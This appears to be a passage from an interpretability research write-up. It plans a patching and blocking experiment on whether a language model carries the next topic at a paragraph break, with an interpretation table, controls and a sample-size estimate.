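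Blocking everything before the break would nearly reproduce the original transplant, since the model would have only the break to work from. The other conditions would show what it does when it has a choice:

| Result | What it would mean |
|---|---|
| The patch changes the subject to kidney disease | The model follows the break even when the prompt disagrees |
| The patch changes nothing, and the model loses the subject only without the earlier text | The topic is decodable at the break, but the model hardly uses it |
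| The model loses the subject only without the break | The break is the main route by which the topic reaches the paragraph |
| The model loses the subject only without both | Either source is enough |
| The model loses the subject without either one | It needs both, perhaps the prompt for the topic and the break for its place in the list |

If the model can get the topic from either the break or the prompt, the patch could succeed or fail, because the two would indicate different topics after patching. A failed patch would not by itself show that the break is unimportant, so the experiment also needs the blocking.

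The experiment would also need controls. Copying a break's own activations back into the same run should change nothing. Patching the activations at the topic's name in the prompt should change what the model writes about, which would confirm that the method can detect an effect. Blocking an equal number of irrelevant tokens would show how much damage blocking does regardless of which tokens are blocked. The number of topic pairs matters more than the number of texts. If the patch failed for all of 100 independent pairs, the true success rate would very likely be below 3%.

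A negative result with such prompts might not apply to ordinary articles, because the prompts name the second topic and the model can retrieve it from there at later tokens. In an ordinary article, the model would have to infer the next topic again at later tokens or read it from the activations at the paragraph break, so it may be more likely to use what is stored there. A second version of the test could leave the next topic unnamed and change one earlier sentence so that a different topic follows from it.
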